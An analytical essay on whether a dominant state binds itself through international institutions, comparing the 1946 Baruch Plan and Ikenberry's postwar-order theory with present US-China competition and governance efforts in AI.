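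Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that countries first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons.

On 20 December 1946 the commission approved the plan in principle by 10 votes to 0, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko refusing to take part, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946). Ten days later it adopted its report to the Security Council by the same ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) cabled home that evening. The Soviet veto came on 22 June 1948, when the Council voted 9 to 2 for an American resolution on the commission's reports, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against,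 according to a note in the U.S. State Department's records. The Council then agreed only to pass the reports on to the General Assembly. The records don't support accounts that the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in December 1946 or abstained in the Security Council.

American influence was therefore good at producing majorities, and the Soviets objected to this. Soviet objections held in the National Library of New Zealand describe the proposed authority as an international trust that the United States would dominate through votes it could always count on. According to the Australian cable, Gromyko told the commission that removing the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter. He had a point, since a year earlier the great powers had accepted the Charter only because it gave each of them a veto.

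The American nuclear monopoly failed to win Soviet agreement to international control for several reasons. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, so Stalin had little reason to accept permanent control to end a temporary American advantage. The Americans could not plausibly threaten to use the bomb over a treaty, and they had fewer than a dozen. The reward for cooperation, American disarmament, would come only after mines and plants were under control. Meanwhile, the American bomb factories kept running. According to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, the plant worked at full speed throughout the talks.

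It is also unclear how much either side wanted an agreement. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. According to Time's *Atomic Age*, Baruch treated suggested changes to the plan as an outrage and wanted an immediate vote. He accepted a Canadian compromise after most of the commission turned against him. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov, his foreign minister, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. A more flexible American negotiator might not have secured an agreement either.

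The Baruch Plan is the best test from the 1940s of how much dominance helps in negotiations, because the American lead was at its height and the shared enemy was gone. Its failure suggests that a lead in a decisive technology gives little bargaining power if the rival expects to catch up and needs nothing the leader is ready to give. Both may be true of rivals in AI.

### Who leads in AI, and by how much

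The United States has a larger share of the computing power behind AI than it had of the world's factories in 1945. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the American think tank Brookings, reports the United Nations scientific panel's figures. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. These figures match a 2025 count by the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated that its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Chinese operators also have reasons to keep quiet about what they own, so China's true share could be higher.

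The lead in models is much narrower. Stanford University's AI Index reports that in a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model was 9 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and under 2 per cent ahead by February 2025. Epoch AI, which uses harder tests, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb. Both AI estimates predate the strongest models of 2026, and a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power may fall behind as training runs grow. But the Chinese government can reasonably expect to catch up, as the Soviet government could in 1946. Many Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so American companies cannot count on other countries needing theirs.

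Spending figures are harder to compare. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, compares a forecast of $98 billion in Chinese AI investment in 2025 with $110 billion of reported private investment in the United States. The American figure leaves out public money and is a year older.

The lead in chips is only partly American. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, but TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. The chips also need memory that comes mainly from South Korea, and TSMC prints their finest features with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. In 1945 the United States had its gold and its factories at home, but to withhold chips today it needs its allies to cooperate, as the Dutch and Japanese governments did in 2023 when they limited exports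 of chipmaking equipment to China.

The sharpest difference from the 1940s is who owns the technology. The American government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made material for the bomb, although private contractors ran them, and in 1946 Congress made it the owner of all such material in the country. Truman could offer to hand the technology over because his government owned it. Frontier AI models belong to a few companies. By Epoch AI's count, companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a review of a book on AI governance, argues that the companies that own these models decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, while states keep formidable powers over markets, chips and the companies themselves.

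Governments have begun to include company executives in meetings with heads of state. France invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with the G7 leaders in June 2026, and in July a new commission, supported by a United Nations agency, brought presidents and prime ministers together with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. These meetings don't give the companies a vote in an international institution, but the drafters of an AI agreement would have to learn most of what they need from firms whose business it would restrict. The men who wrote the IMF's articles did not depend on companies in this way for information about the gold in Fort Knox, because the US government held it.

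### What governments can still compel

The companies' power has limits. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily sort customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which it called a narrow problem. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the order by 1 July without ever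 explaining it.

So one government could cut off two leading models around the world within a day, whereas in 1945 Washington needed months of negotiation to get a promise from London. But the June order did nothing to establish common rules, and it gave every foreign customer a reason to look for another supplier. Cameron Kerry, who wrote the Brookings briefing with Tanner, argued in July that the order had hurt the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

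The November export rule is more deliberate. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips from data centres in third countries. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A foreign operator that starts renting its chips to such customers after the sale also needs permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

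The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. It removes an earlier control on the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The restrictions now apply mainly to chips, although the June order showed that the government can still restrict a particular model.

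This gives Washington a good deal of power over third countries, but there are two reasons to doubt how far that power will extend. The first is legal. Officials had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside export law and had supported a bill to change that, which suggests they thought a new law was necessary. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out this history and notes that the Commerce Department issued the rule "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign of disagreement inside the government. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, and the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

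The second doubt is that withholding a good encourages others to make it. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that its absence had helped competitors attract more customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, but at a Shanghai conference that July Huawei showed a system that links many of its own chips to train large models. Export controls may slow China for years and also shorten the time in which American chips are worth bargaining for.

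The United States has a large lead in computing power and a small one in models. It has strong ways to pressure other countries and could offer them chips as an incentive if it chose. It lacks the third part of dominance, since it has so far refused global rules for AI.

### A pair of leaders

The obvious substitute for one dominant state is the two states that together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in those supercomputers. This is Snidal's case of two states that can each contribute half of what is needed. The joint work of the United States and the Soviet Union on the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent.

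Snidal's reasoning is weaker when states must limit training. Snidal assumes that each state asks only whether it gains more than it gives up, but under a limit on training each will also ask whether the other gains more than it does. Snidal argued in a later article (1991) that this worry matters most when there are only two states, because with many rivals a loss to one of them matters less. Wilkinson and colleagues judged in March that neither government could accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, and China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training. The alert channel that the two agreed in September does not require either concession, but limits on training would.

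### A group of suppliers

The states that make chips and chipmaking machines form a second small group, and unlike Kindleberger's leader, they can shut out anyone who does not cooperate. This also has a nuclear precedent. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They agreed to require anyone who bought certain items from them to accept international inspection, and buyers accepted this to get the goods.

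A group of chip suppliers already exists, called Pax Silica, but its aim is to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues, including the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately. Its first practical project is a system for tracking and speeding up shipments, starting with Panama's ports and customs. A system that tracks chips could later help inspectors find large data centres, and that may be Pax Silica's most useful contribution to an AI agreement.

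To follow the London suppliers, the members would have to agree to make buyers of large numbers of chips accept checks on how they use them. The November rule already makes data centres investigate who their customers are, but it does so for one government and targets one set of customers. The nuclear suppliers also included their main rival in the group. A chip group without China could set conditions for third countries, but China could sell chips to any country that refused them.

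### A club that offers access

The remaining substitute is a material incentive, like the loan to Britain. States without frontier AI want chips, models and training, and an institution could offer these to members that accept its rules. The demand is clear from the more than 1,500 written submissions that the United Nations collected before its first global dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

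China is leading the creation of an international AI organization. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Ten of the signatories were African and twelve Asian, and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela also signed, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). No G7 or European Union country signed, The Business Times' *Waico：中国人工智能“俱乐部”的真正意图* (2026) notes. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, attended and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation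 organization* (2026).

The organisation has done well by early measures. China proposed it in July 2025 and had signatures within a year. In November China's legislature became the first to approve the agreement, which by then had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It is less clear when the agreement came into force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business news site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November for both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, which may be a confusion of the two dates.

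The organisation was founded quickly because it required little of its members. Klerk.ru lists the organisation's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. The list doesn't mention inspections or limits on what members build. The example shows that a state without dominance can found an international body in a year and a half if membership requires little, but it doesn't show whether anyone could do the same for a body with power over its strongest member.

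It is also unclear whether China can provide what its members want. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. At the organisation's first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China can supply models cheaply, because its developers already give many away. Computing power is harder to supply while American export controls leave China itself short of the best chips.

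Even so, a government that can join both the American and the Chinese group has little reason to accept demanding rules from either. Britain had no such choice in 1945, because it could not borrow enough anywhere else. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. Brazil and Indonesia, two other founders of the Chinese group, now need an American licence for their imports of advanced chips. China has also invited the European Union to join, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, and UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States in November.

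An American-led club could still make countries a better offer than China could for some years, because it could provide computing power on a scale that China cannot match. It would have to offer members a reliable supply in return for accepting inspections, but customers of American AI learned in June how quickly Washington could cut them off.

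## Ikenberry's argument that a dominant state gains by binding itself

In 1945, much of the world feared that the United States might cut it off, and wanted a promise that the Americans could not easily break. G. John Ikenberry has the best-known explanation of why the Americans made such a promise and why other governments believed it. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) compares what the winners did after the wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. He argues that leading states relied increasingly on institutional binding, the use of lasting organisations and rules to limit what states, including the strongest, can do with their power.

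### The bargain, step by step

His argument has five steps:

1. A state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power just when the old rules have collapsed.
2. It can dominate the other states, abandon them and go home, or transform its temporary advantage into an order that they accept.
3. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and they hold back their cooperation while they fear either.
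4. Institutions limit what a state can get out of being strong at a particular moment, so they calm both fears.
5. The winner gives up some short-term gains, and in return the others agree to a lasting order that suits it.

Ikenberry uses the term "strategic restraint" for a winning state's choice to limit its own use of power in return for other states' cooperation. The winner gains by locking in favourable arrangements that outlast its dominance.

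A weaker state that fears abandonment wants the dominant state's troops and money close by, while one that fears domination wants them at a distance. An institution can ease both fears, because membership makes it harder for the dominant state to leave and gives weaker members a say while it stays.

The idea that institutions limit the returns to power comes from domestic constitutions. A party that loses an election accepts the result because the winner can't outlaw the party or cancel the next election. Ikenberry calls an international order constitutional to the degree that its institutions similarly limit what winners can do to losers, and he acknowledges that none of the great settlements fully achieved this.

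The winner also has to expect its power to decline, a point Henry Nau draws from the book in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange between Jervis, Nau and Schweller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a winner free of rules could gain 10 in the first decade after the war, 5 in the second, and nothing after that as the others recover. Inside an institution it would gain 6 a decade for four decades, a total of 24 instead of 15. But if it expects to stay dominant, it could gain 10 in each of the four decades without rules, a total of 40, so it should refuse to be bound. Impatience has a similar effect. If its leaders value each decade half as much as the one before, acting without rules is worth 12.5 to them and the institution 11.25.

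The weaker states face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because they expect the other side to break it once it is strong enough. After a great war, the leading state already is. Ikenberry adds that if the weaker states expect the leader to decline, they might do better to refuse and wait for a better offer. Britain couldn't wait in 1945 because it needed dollars within months, but a state that could feed and arm itself without American help had more time.

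### The power gap and democracy

Ikenberry argues that the bargain is easier to strike when the leading state is much more powerful than the others. The leader then has more to offer and is more able to give up present gains for later ones, while the weaker states have more to fear from the leader and a stronger desire to limit its power.

Binding is also easier between democracies, because their institutions are "stickier", or harder to abandon. A democracy debates its decisions in the open, so other governments can see a change coming. Foreign officials can lobby its legislature and ministries. It also changes course slowly, because many people have to agree. A ruler who answers to nobody can drop a promise when his mood changes. Ikenberry's example is Tsar Alexander I, whose personal and eccentric diplomacy helped defeat the plan for a general security guarantee in 1815.

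The settlement of 1919 is awkward for the theory because the bargain failed even though most of the leading victors were democracies and the European governments wanted an American commitment. Ikenberry blames mainly accidents, especially Wilson's stubbornness and the poor use of American power. In *Pushing Restraint* (2001), his review of the book, the historian J. M. Roberts gives a less accidental reason: the United States demobilised so fast that much of its military power had gone before the treaty talks were properly under way. Roberts also recalls how often British governments in the nineteenth century exasperated other Europeans by saying that they could not commit their successors. A democracy's promise is harder to withdraw because many people must agree, but that also makes it harder to give, as Wilson found when the Senate rejected the League.

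There are so few settlements to compare that the effect of a wide power gap is hard to separate from the effect of democracy. The 1945 settlement fits the theory best, but the gap was at its widest then and the main partners in western Europe were also democracies, so that case can't be used to tell which condition mattered more.

### Contracts, shared ideas and structures

Ikenberry distinguishes his view from two others. Robert Keohane and the scholars who follow him treat institutions as contracts that help states make deals more easily and catch cheating. Constructivists treat institutions as shared ideas about what states are and how they should behave, and argue that these ideas shape what governments want.

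For Keohane, the IMF let members see one another's reserves and policies, and it became most important once American power had waned. A constructivist would stress the belief behind it, that a country's exchange rate is a legitimate concern of other countries. For Ikenberry, the IMF mattered from the start. It was also a means of political control, which the United States used to commit others to open payments while accepting some limits on itself.

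The views also differ over what happens when a strong state could gain by breaking a rule. If the institution is a contract, the state compares the gain with the loss of reputation and future deals. If the institution has shaped the state's identity, the state may not consider breaking the rule at all. On Ikenberry's account, the state would lose too much by leaving, because companies, ministries and allies have come to depend on the rule. An exporter who has spent ten years selling abroad will lobby to keep markets open, and each such exporter makes it harder for the next government to close them. In 2000 Ikenberry went as far as writing that cheating among the advanced industrial countries could no longer happen, or would not matter if it did.

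### What the United States gave up and what it kept

The terms of the postwar institutions show how far the United States bound itself. Ikenberry counts NATO as part of the same settlement, although it was founded four years after the war ended.

| | What the United States conceded | What it kept | What others received |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | A fixed gold value for the dollar, and a clause that let members restrict imports from a country whose currency ran short | About 28 per cent of the planned votes, and the head office | Credit up to a limit, and a say over exchange rates |
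| United Nations | A veto for four other governments | Its own veto, including over amendments to the Charter | A veto for each great power, and a vote in the General Assembly for everyone |
| NATO, from 1949 | A promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all | The right to decide what action to take in response | An American commitment that would be hard to withdraw |

Each member of the IMF had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its subscription, so the United States held a slightly smaller share of the votes than of the money. Amendments needed four-fifths of the votes, which gave the United States a veto over them too. The clause on scarce currencies was a bigger concession, because it would have let Europe discriminate against American goods. The IMF never used it, even when Europe ran out of dollars in 1947. When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the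 International Court of Justice in 1946, the Senate excluded domestic matters and let the United States decide which matters were domestic.

Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible", but writes that the institutions inevitably set some limits on it too. The historian Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, puts more weight on what the others failed to get. Keynes wanted a large overdraft for countries in deficit, but the Americans refused. In March 1946, on his way home from a meeting with American officials, he wrote an article condemning their policy and urging Britain to stay out of the new institutions, which it had already signed up to in December 1945. Colleagues persuaded him not to publish it, because Britain still needed the American loan.

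The private papers of the period don't show a leading state eager to bind itself either. In May 1942, as Trachtenberg recounts, Roosevelt told Molotov that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and possibly China should police the world and disarm everyone else, including France. If a country threatened the peace, they would blockade it and then, if necessary, bomb it. He made the same argument to Stalin at Tehran in November 1943. This plan for four states to dominate the rest together differs a good deal from the club of democracies that Ikenberry has sometimes attributed to Roosevelt. But Ikenberry has also written that until Yalta the president was working towards a peacekeeping organisation of the great powers.

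Wertheim goes further in *Instrumental Internationalism*. He argues that the planners who had put American military power first came to support a world organisation because they thought it would make American leadership acceptable, especially to Americans who associated power politics with Europe. In his account, they did not expect the organisation to constrain American military power.

Ikenberry's theory can accommodate selfish motives, since lock-in is a selfish aim. The disagreement is about who needed persuading. If it was the British and the French, the institution had to contain limits that they could see and use, whereas appealing principles and a secure veto would have been enough for the American public. The drafting record gives Ikenberry some support. At Dumbarton Oaks, the American delegates wanted to stop a great power from voting on its own disputes, and Roosevelt cabled Stalin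 to urge him to agree. Stalin refused, so the Charter limits the United States slightly less than Roosevelt had proposed. His proposal would have restricted the United States little, however, because he could expect a friendly majority on the Council.

In *A World of Our Making*, published in Democracy Journal, Ikenberry describes the shift to running a liberal order as "not entirely deliberate". NATO fits his theory better than the wartime texts do, but it was drafted after the war. The planners of 1942 to 1944 wanted lock-in, but they accepted most of the limits on their own country one at a time, because other governments would not have signed otherwise.

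### The Soviet Union, inside one institution and outside the other

The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, its army held eastern Europe, and it could do without American money. Ikenberry's two conditions give little reason to expect such a state to accept binding institutions, and he makes his main claim only for the industrial democracies. But the American planners designed both the IMF and the United Nations with the Soviet Union as a founding member. It joined the United Nations and stayed out of the IMF, so its choices help show the limits of the theory.

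The Soviet delegation took the Bretton Woods conference seriously. It asked for an IMF subscription close to Britain's, mainly for the prestige, and got $1.2 billion against Britain's $1.3 billion. The articles also let a member change its exchange rate without the IMF's consent if the change did not affect other members' transactions, which suited a government that controlled all its foreign trade. On the last day Moscow agreed to subscribe $1.2 billion to the World Bank as well. It then let the deadline of 31 December 1945 pass without signing.

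Membership would have given the Soviet Union about 12 per cent of the votes. This would have let it block little except a uniform change in the gold value of all currencies, which needed the consent of every member with at least a tenth of the subscriptions. It would have had to report its gold reserves, gold output and balance of payments, which it treated as state secrets. Documents published after the Soviet collapse show that some economic officials favoured joining, mainly because they hoped for credit. The Foreign Ministry advised against it in late December, partly because Washington had offered no loan and might take Soviet membership as a sign of weakness.

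The Soviet Union's veto meant that it could not be outvoted on substantive matters in the United Nations Security Council. Soviet delegates had also helped to write the Charter, and Roberts complains that *After Victory* does not show how much they contributed. Moscow learned the disadvantage of staying away in 1950. It began boycotting the Council in January over China's seat, and in June the Council recommended military help for South Korea with no Soviet delegate there to veto it. The delegate was back by August.

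The Soviet Union therefore joined the UN, which could not bind it, but not the IMF, which could have bound it a little. Ikenberry would explain this by its regime, but a simpler explanation is that it expected other members to outvote it in the IMF and expected no money in return. The history of other communist states helps to decide between these explanations. Yugoslavia joined the IMF at the start and stayed, with Western aid, after it broke with Stalin in 1948. Poland, firmly in the Soviet bloc, left in 1950, and Czechoslovakia lost its membership in 1954 after a dispute over the information it owed. Romania joined in 1972 and Hungary in 1982, and Beijing took over China's seat in 1980. All of these were one-party states, but their need for credit and their freedom from Moscow changed. The need for credit seems to have mattered more than democracy, at least for the decision to join. None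 of them was a great power, though, so they are weak evidence of whether a great-power dictatorship would accept limits on itself.

Ikenberry argues, more boldly, that Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO in 1990 partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would take advantage of them. Glaser (2019), a critic of the idea of a liberal order, objects that the idea focuses on relations among members and explains little about relations with outsiders. Later events in Europe partly support Glaser. The treaty on German unification barred foreign troops from being stationed in the former East Germany, and that promise has largely held. But no treaty promised that NATO would not expand beyond Germany, and the alliance admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999.

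Trachtenberg argues that the Cold War stayed fairly peaceful because the two sides came to respect each other's power and interests. Truman said privately in July 1945 that he did not think a "Slav Europe" would be so bad. Rivals can reach this kind of understanding without an institution or much trust, but it gives the weaker states between them no say.

### Can institutions restrain their strongest member?

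In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), the political scientist Randall Schweller praised Ikenberry's attempt to explain restraint but doubted that binding institutions limit a dominant state. He argued, in a passage Nau quotes, that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". In his view, an institution strong enough to bind its weaker members has a strong state behind it and is that state's instrument, while one independent of the strong state lacks the power to bind it.

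The dilemma assumes that only a greater force can bind a strong state, but an institution can also do so by making it easier for many weaker states to act together. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled against President Bush's tariffs on imported steel, which gave the European Union a legal basis for retaliatory tariffs. Bush lifted the tariffs on steel within a month. The organisation had no power of its own over the United States, but its ruling made it easier for the Europeans to use theirs.

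Robert Jervis accepts Schweller's point that in a crisis, no institution will stop leaders who decide that vital interests require breaking a rule. But by then the institution may already have influenced what they want and what they are able to do. Officials get used to working through it, interest groups grow up around it, and governments never acquire some tools because the institution made them unnecessary. Jervis thinks NATO is one reason Germany has no nuclear weapons, since membership met many of its needs for security and status. He also finds an effect on the Soviet side, where in December 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the leadership's chief ideologue, argued against sending troops into Poland because Moscow had invested too much in its peace diplomacy to change course.

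Schweller replied that this argument is almost impossible to disprove, because whenever a state breaks a rule, a defender of institutions can say that it would have broken more rules without them. He proposed a test: if institutions slowly change what states want, members should break the rules less often over the decades, even while the leading state declines. If members break them more often as it declines, the institutions mostly reflected its power.

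Trachtenberg gives a less friendly reading of the German example. He says that West Germany gave up nuclear weapons in 1963 because the United States made it do so, and he uses this to argue that allies deferred to Washington out of fear of what it might do otherwise. West Germany's decision could therefore be evidence of either reassurance or pressure, and only the German and American papers of the time can show which one led to it.

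Trachtenberg accepts half of Ikenberry's case about NATO as a whole. A formal alliance with a dozen members made it much harder for the United States to leave Europe than a simple promise to defend Germany would have, so NATO did ease its allies' fear of abandonment. But he finds little sign that it eased their fear of domination by limiting what the United States could do. In the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, the Americans planned with Britain and France in a separate group outside NATO and were ready to act alone if those two refused. They had also set up their own military command in Europe so that they could act without the alliance. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, called NATO "a device for disguising the fact that America had a stranglehold on Europe".

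Yet the Europeans often got their way. In 1950 the United States threatened to withhold troops unless they accepted rapid German rearmament, and it had to back down. Four years later the French parliament rejected the European army that Washington wanted. Trachtenberg argues that the United States could not build a counterweight to the Soviet Union without its allies, so it had to take their refusals seriously whatever the treaty said. If he is right, American restraint depended on how much Washington needed its allies, and would weaken once it needed them less.

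Schweller had suggested another explanation for why nobody formed an alliance against the United States after the Cold War: the other democracies didn't think it meant them harm. Nau called this an odd argument for a realist (a scholar who explains politics between states mainly by power), since it relies on what kind of state the United States is. Schweller answered that being a liberal democracy does not determine a country's foreign policy, as the United States had been both isolationist and interventionist. Nau also noted that the Soviet Union had used institutions heavily to hold its own bloc together. The existence of an institution therefore does not show whether its leader restrains itself.

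### After the Iraq war

Ikenberry has revised his claims more than once. In 1998, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, he could point out that his opponents had wrongly predicted that the Western alliances would weaken after the Soviet threat disappeared. Then, in 2003, the George W. Bush administration invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authority. In the preface to his 2011 book, *Liberal Leviathan*, Ikenberry separated two versions of his earlier argument. In the strong version, the United States had bound itself so tightly that it could not break free. In the weak version, a president could try to break free, but would not want to, and would suffer for it if he did.

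Bush did try, so the strong version failed. Ikenberry wrote that the administration "may well have paid a price" and noted that it retreated from its policies in its last years. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth had argued in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that the United States suffered very little for them. According to a 2011 symposium on the book, states kept working with Washington where it suited them or where they had to. There is evidence for both views. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, and France and Germany opposed the war in public. But no ally left NATO, which took over the international force in Afghanistan in August 2003. The allies' loyalty shows that they were locked in, but it also meant that the leader could break the rules with only modest consequences.

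*Liberal Leviathan* also describes the postwar order as hierarchical, with the United States as its "owner and operator", providing security and open markets in return for special privileges. Critics on the left think this concedes their point. The Nation's *Soft Sells*, a review of Ikenberry's work, holds that empires too have often ruled loosely and justified themselves in moral terms, so the distinction between empire and hegemony matters little. But it matters to a government deciding whether to sign an agreement with a dominant state. West Germany could refuse an American plan in 1950 and survive, while Hungary could not leave the Soviet alliance in 1956.

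Ikenberry returned to the book in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), after the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. He has conceded that his original explanation for why the order held after 1989 was too strong. The theory of institutions he drew on also allows for the reverse of lock-in, because an institution lasts while it keeps benefiting people with the power to keep it. An open economy creates exporters who defend it, but it also creates workers who lose from it, and if enough people think they are losing, each step towards openness strengthens the opposition to the next.

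After 2016, the United States imposed tariffs and blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until the body stopped work in December 2019, while the other large economies mostly continued to support the organisation. Jervis had expected something like this because he thought American power and insularity let the United States resist influences that changed the Europeans. This evidence suggests that the postwar institutions bound their other members more than they bound the United States, which designed them.

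Even the benefits of lock-in are open to question. The strictest economic rule the United States accepted was the dollar's fixed gold value, which Nixon abandoned in 1971. According to figures Trachtenberg cites, world imports and exports together rose only from 22.5 to 23.8 per cent of output between 1960 and 1969, then climbed to 61.5 per cent by 2008. So trade didn't need that rule, and may have grown faster without it, because governments defending a fixed rate had often restricted imports and capital. Ikenberry could answer that the IMF survived, along with the trade negotiations and the habit of settling monetary and trade questions together.

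### Telling restraint from disguised dominance

A restrained leader and a clever dominant one can look alike for years, because both set up institutions and usually follow the rules. They behave differently when the rules hurt them. Four kinds of evidence would help tell them apart.

| Evidence | A restrained leader | A disguised dominant state | The American record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule becomes costly | It complies, or pays for breaking it | It breaks or rewrites the rule | Dropped the steel tariffs in 2003, ended the gold link in 1971 |
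| It loses votes | It stays and accepts some defeats | It leaves, or joins only where it has a veto | Left the World Health Organization in 2026, kept its seat on the Security Council |
| Its private papers | Limits on itself are the price of others' consent | Limits are for show | Mixed for 1942 to 1945 |
| It doesn't need its partners | It still holds back | It acts alone | Ready to act alone over Berlin |

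The last kind of evidence is the most useful and the hardest to find. A leader that needs its allies will treat them with care whether or not an institution requires it, so the allies' successes prove little about the institution. A good test would be a rule that the leader obeyed to its own disadvantage when nobody could retaliate and it needed nothing from the other members. Where behaviour can't settle the question, private papers can help if they show officials rejecting an option they wanted because a rule forbade it. Berlin is evidence against Ikenberry's argument, but it is an unusually demanding test, because almost any government would put its own judgement first when nuclear war was possible.

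Departures from the rules have not become rarer, as Schweller's test would require. The United States invaded Iraq and disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body decades after it ended the dollar's link to gold, and in January 2026 it left the World Health Organization, where it had one vote like every other member. But a list of broken rules is a poor measure without a count of the rules the United States kept, which rarely make the news.

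Two rulings against the United States suggest that it obeyed rules when it could not block their enforcement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that it had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The Court depends on the Security Council to enforce its judgments. When Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. It had no such veto in the steel dispute, where the rules let the European Union retaliate without American consent.

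## Would a leader in AI bind itself?

Other countries might one day be unable to retaliate against a country far ahead in AI the way the Europeans could over steel. Whether the leader would accept limits before then depends on how far Ikenberry's four premises hold for AI: the leader has gained a windfall of power, other states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, it expects its advantage to fade, and the main parties are democracies.

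### Ikenberry's premises applied to AI

There has been no windfall yet. The American lead in computing power is large, but its lead in models is a matter of months, and the old international rules have not collapsed as they had in 1945. People who expect a windfall expect it from future AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it got such AI first. The extreme case is a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to prevail in every kind of contest indefinitely. They think it far from certain that AI could give any country this, since the country would also need protection against retaliation, but a rival might act on the fear alone. Under an agreement drafted in advance, the leader would therefore be limiting power it does not yet have. That is easier than giving up power it already holds, but officials cannot say how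 much they would be giving up.

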